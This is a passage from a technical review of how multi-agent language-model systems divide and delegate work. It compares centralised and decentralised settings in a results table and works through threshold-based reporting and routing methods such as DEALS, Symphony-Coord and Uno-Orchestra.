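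In five of the six cases, some setting between the extremes had the highest average accuracy, but the details suggest that mixing central and local control was not the reason. The table lists the settings that separate the effect of dividing the task from the effect of who handles the pieces. At d = 0.0001, only one piece in 5,000 goes to the decentralised team, and at d = 0.5 all of them do.

| Test | Whole task, centralised (d = 0) | Small pieces, centralised (d = 0.0001) | Small pieces, decentralised (d = 0.5) | Whole task, decentralised (d = 1) | Best setting in between |
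|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 75.0% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 88.7% (d = 0.9999) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 60.0% | 58.1% | 48.1% | 66.7% (d = 0.6) |
| MMLU-Pro, BBH memory | 66.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 85.6% (d = 0.5) |
| MMLU-Pro, own memory | 70.5% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 64.3% | 84.8% (d = 0.25 and 0.5001) |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 63.3% | 69.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% (d = 0.5001) |
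| SMFR (share prices) | 24.3% | 41.1% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 41.1% (d = 0.0001) |

On BBH, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 75.0% with almost nothing delegated to the decentralised team. Averaged over the six cases, dividing the task raised the centralised team's accuracy by about 18 points and the decentralised team's by about 11. Giving the small pieces to the decentralised team instead of the centralised one added only about 2 points.

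Most of the best settings sent all or nearly all of the pieces to one team. On RBench-T and on SMFR, the share-price task from Jwalapuram and colleagues, nearly every piece went to the centralised team. On MMLU-Pro with the BBH memory, every piece went to the decentralised team. On AIME, the best setting sent one piece in five to the decentralised team, but it beat the nearly all-centralised setting at d = 0.5001 by only 0.8 points, less than one problem out of 90.

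Thirteen settings were also intermediate and only two were at the extremes, so chance alone would favour the middle when scores are close. Peng and colleagues don't claim that mixing caused the gains, and they add that they cannot isolate the effect of division because the intermediate settings also change how the system carries out the work and combines the answers. The centralised team's 21.7% on BBH is so far below the other scores in that row that it may be partly due to a flaw specific to that setting, such as trouble with the answer format.

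Delegating larger pieces made accuracy vary more between repeated runs. In all six cases, the variance was 1.1 to 4.0 times as high as with small pieces. Leaving everything to the decentralised team could make accuracy vary even more. With the MMLU-Pro memory, the team's two runs scored about 46% and 82%.

### Adjusting while the work is under way

A fixed setting can't respond if the work changes. A simple way to adjust is to let each agent act on its own until its situation drifts past a threshold, and only then communicate. ADACOR's machines do something similar when they raise their autonomy after a breakdown.

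Suppose the energy use of each of the factory's twelve cells goes up or down by 1 kilowatt every minute, with equal probability. If all of them report every minute, the plant agent receives 12 messages a minute and always knows the total. If a cell reports only when its use has moved 3 kilowatts from the last figure it sent, it reports every nine minutes on average, and the plant agent receives about 1.3 messages a minute. Each cell can be off by at most 2 kilowatts without reporting, so the plant agent's total is never wrong by more than 24 kilowatts. Raising the threshold to 6 kilowatts cuts the messages by another three quarters but lets the error reach 60 kilowatts.

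A sudden jump in one cell still triggers a message at once, so the team stays responsive to the events that matter most. However, the plant must hold back a reserve as large as the possible error. The team also cannot tell whether a silent cell has nothing to report or has crashed.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, apply a threshold to the decision to pass on work. In their system, tasks of different types arrive at different agents, and each agent knows only its own state and what its direct neighbours report. For a task of type d, agent i gives neighbour j the score

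R = Bᵢ − Bⱼ + V(qⱼ − qᵢ),

where B is an agent's backlog of such tasks, q is its past success rate with them and V sets how much success counts against waiting. The agent forwards the task to the neighbour with the highest score, but only if that score exceeds a margin, m. Otherwise it keeps the task.

Let V be 10 and m be 2. An agent with five tasks waiting and a success rate of 80% has a neighbour with three tasks waiting and a rate of 60%. The score is 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, so the agent keeps the task. If the agent's backlog grows to eight, the score is 3 and the task moves.

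The margin prevents pointless moves. If two equally good agents had backlogs of five and four, a rule without a margin would forward a task and leave them with four and five. DEALS also forbids sending a task straight back and limits how many times it can move. Huang and colleagues report that DEALS had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared and between 4.7 and 22.7 times the throughput of the others. Routing requires no extra calls to a language model. However, the agents learn their success rates in a warm-up phase and then keep them fixed, so the system reacts to a growing queue but not to an agent that has started to fail.

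*Symphony-Coord* (2026) draws up a shortlist of suitable agents for each task, picks one and updates its estimates when the result comes in. It gives a bonus to agents with few past tasks, so that they get tested, at the risk of some failures. In a simplified version, an agent's score is its success rate plus 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks it has tried. An agent with 70 successes in 100 tries scores 0.80, and one with 6 in 10 scores 0.92, so the newer agent gets the next task. If it fails twice, its score drops to 0.79 and the next task goes to the established agent.

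Other systems train a central router to decide how much to delegate. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang and colleagues, 2025) trains an orchestrator, the "puppeteer", to choose which agent acts next. Kim and colleagues note that its improvements come from compact structures in which agents take repeated turns, not from larger teams.

*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with 7 billion parameters as the router. At each turn, the router either answers directly or divides the task. For each part, it chooses one of nine larger models and a method, such as step-by-step reasoning or running code. Independent parts run in parallel. The router first learned to imitate 61,201 successful examples from a stronger orchestrator, then learned by trial and error on 2,976 questions that both it and the orchestrator had failed.

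The reward for this second stage combines accuracy and cost. A correct answer earns between 0.9, if it was as expensive as possible, and 1.0, if it was nearly free. A wrong answer earns at most 0.1, so the router gains little by choosing a cheap method that fails. The reward can still favor a less accurate method if it is much cheaper. Ignoring the small credit for wrong answers, a free method that is right 82% of the time earns slightly more on average than the most expensive one at 90%.

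Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0% over 13 benchmarks, about 16% above the best competing workflow system, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question. Some of that saving has little to do with coordination, because the prices of the nine models differ by a factor of more than a hundred and the router sends simple questions straight to a cheap one.

### The cost of deciding

Learned routers don't always learn to tell tasks apart. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined two of their six systems that are supposed to do so. MaAS, running on GPT-5, settled on the cheapest option for web research, where 74% of its steps were single calls to the model. On science questions, it spread its choices almost evenly, as it had before training. MAS-Orchestra nearly always chose between two expensive methods, debate and self-criticism. It chose debate, the heavier of the two, for 85% of the science questions and 79%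 of the harder mathematics problems, so it did not reserve debate for the harder work.

A team can also look adaptive without its agents influencing one another. In the DyLAN system, agents running GPT-5 agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Jang and Kim (2026) therefore argue in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* that evaluations of adaptive teams should measure more than whether the final answer is correct.

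Jwalapuram and colleagues blame the routers' failure partly on the strength of the models. When every option usually gives the right answer, the results reveal little about which is best. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 80 tasks per option to distinguish success rates of 80% and 60%, but about 25,000 to distinguish 81% from 80%. When options are that close, choosing the wrong one does little harm to accuracy but may cost ten times as much, so a router may do better to learn about costs.

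The 45 per cent rule requires less testing, because it needs only a trial with a single agent. How much any such rule helps depends on the share of tasks that suit a team. Suppose a team scores 20 points higher than a single agent on suitable tasks and 20 points lower on the rest, and a selector classifies 87% of tasks correctly. If half of the tasks suit a team, the selector beats always using one agent by 7.4 points. If only a tenth do, the losses from wrongly choosing a team outweigh the gains, and the selector does 0.6 points worse than always using one agent.
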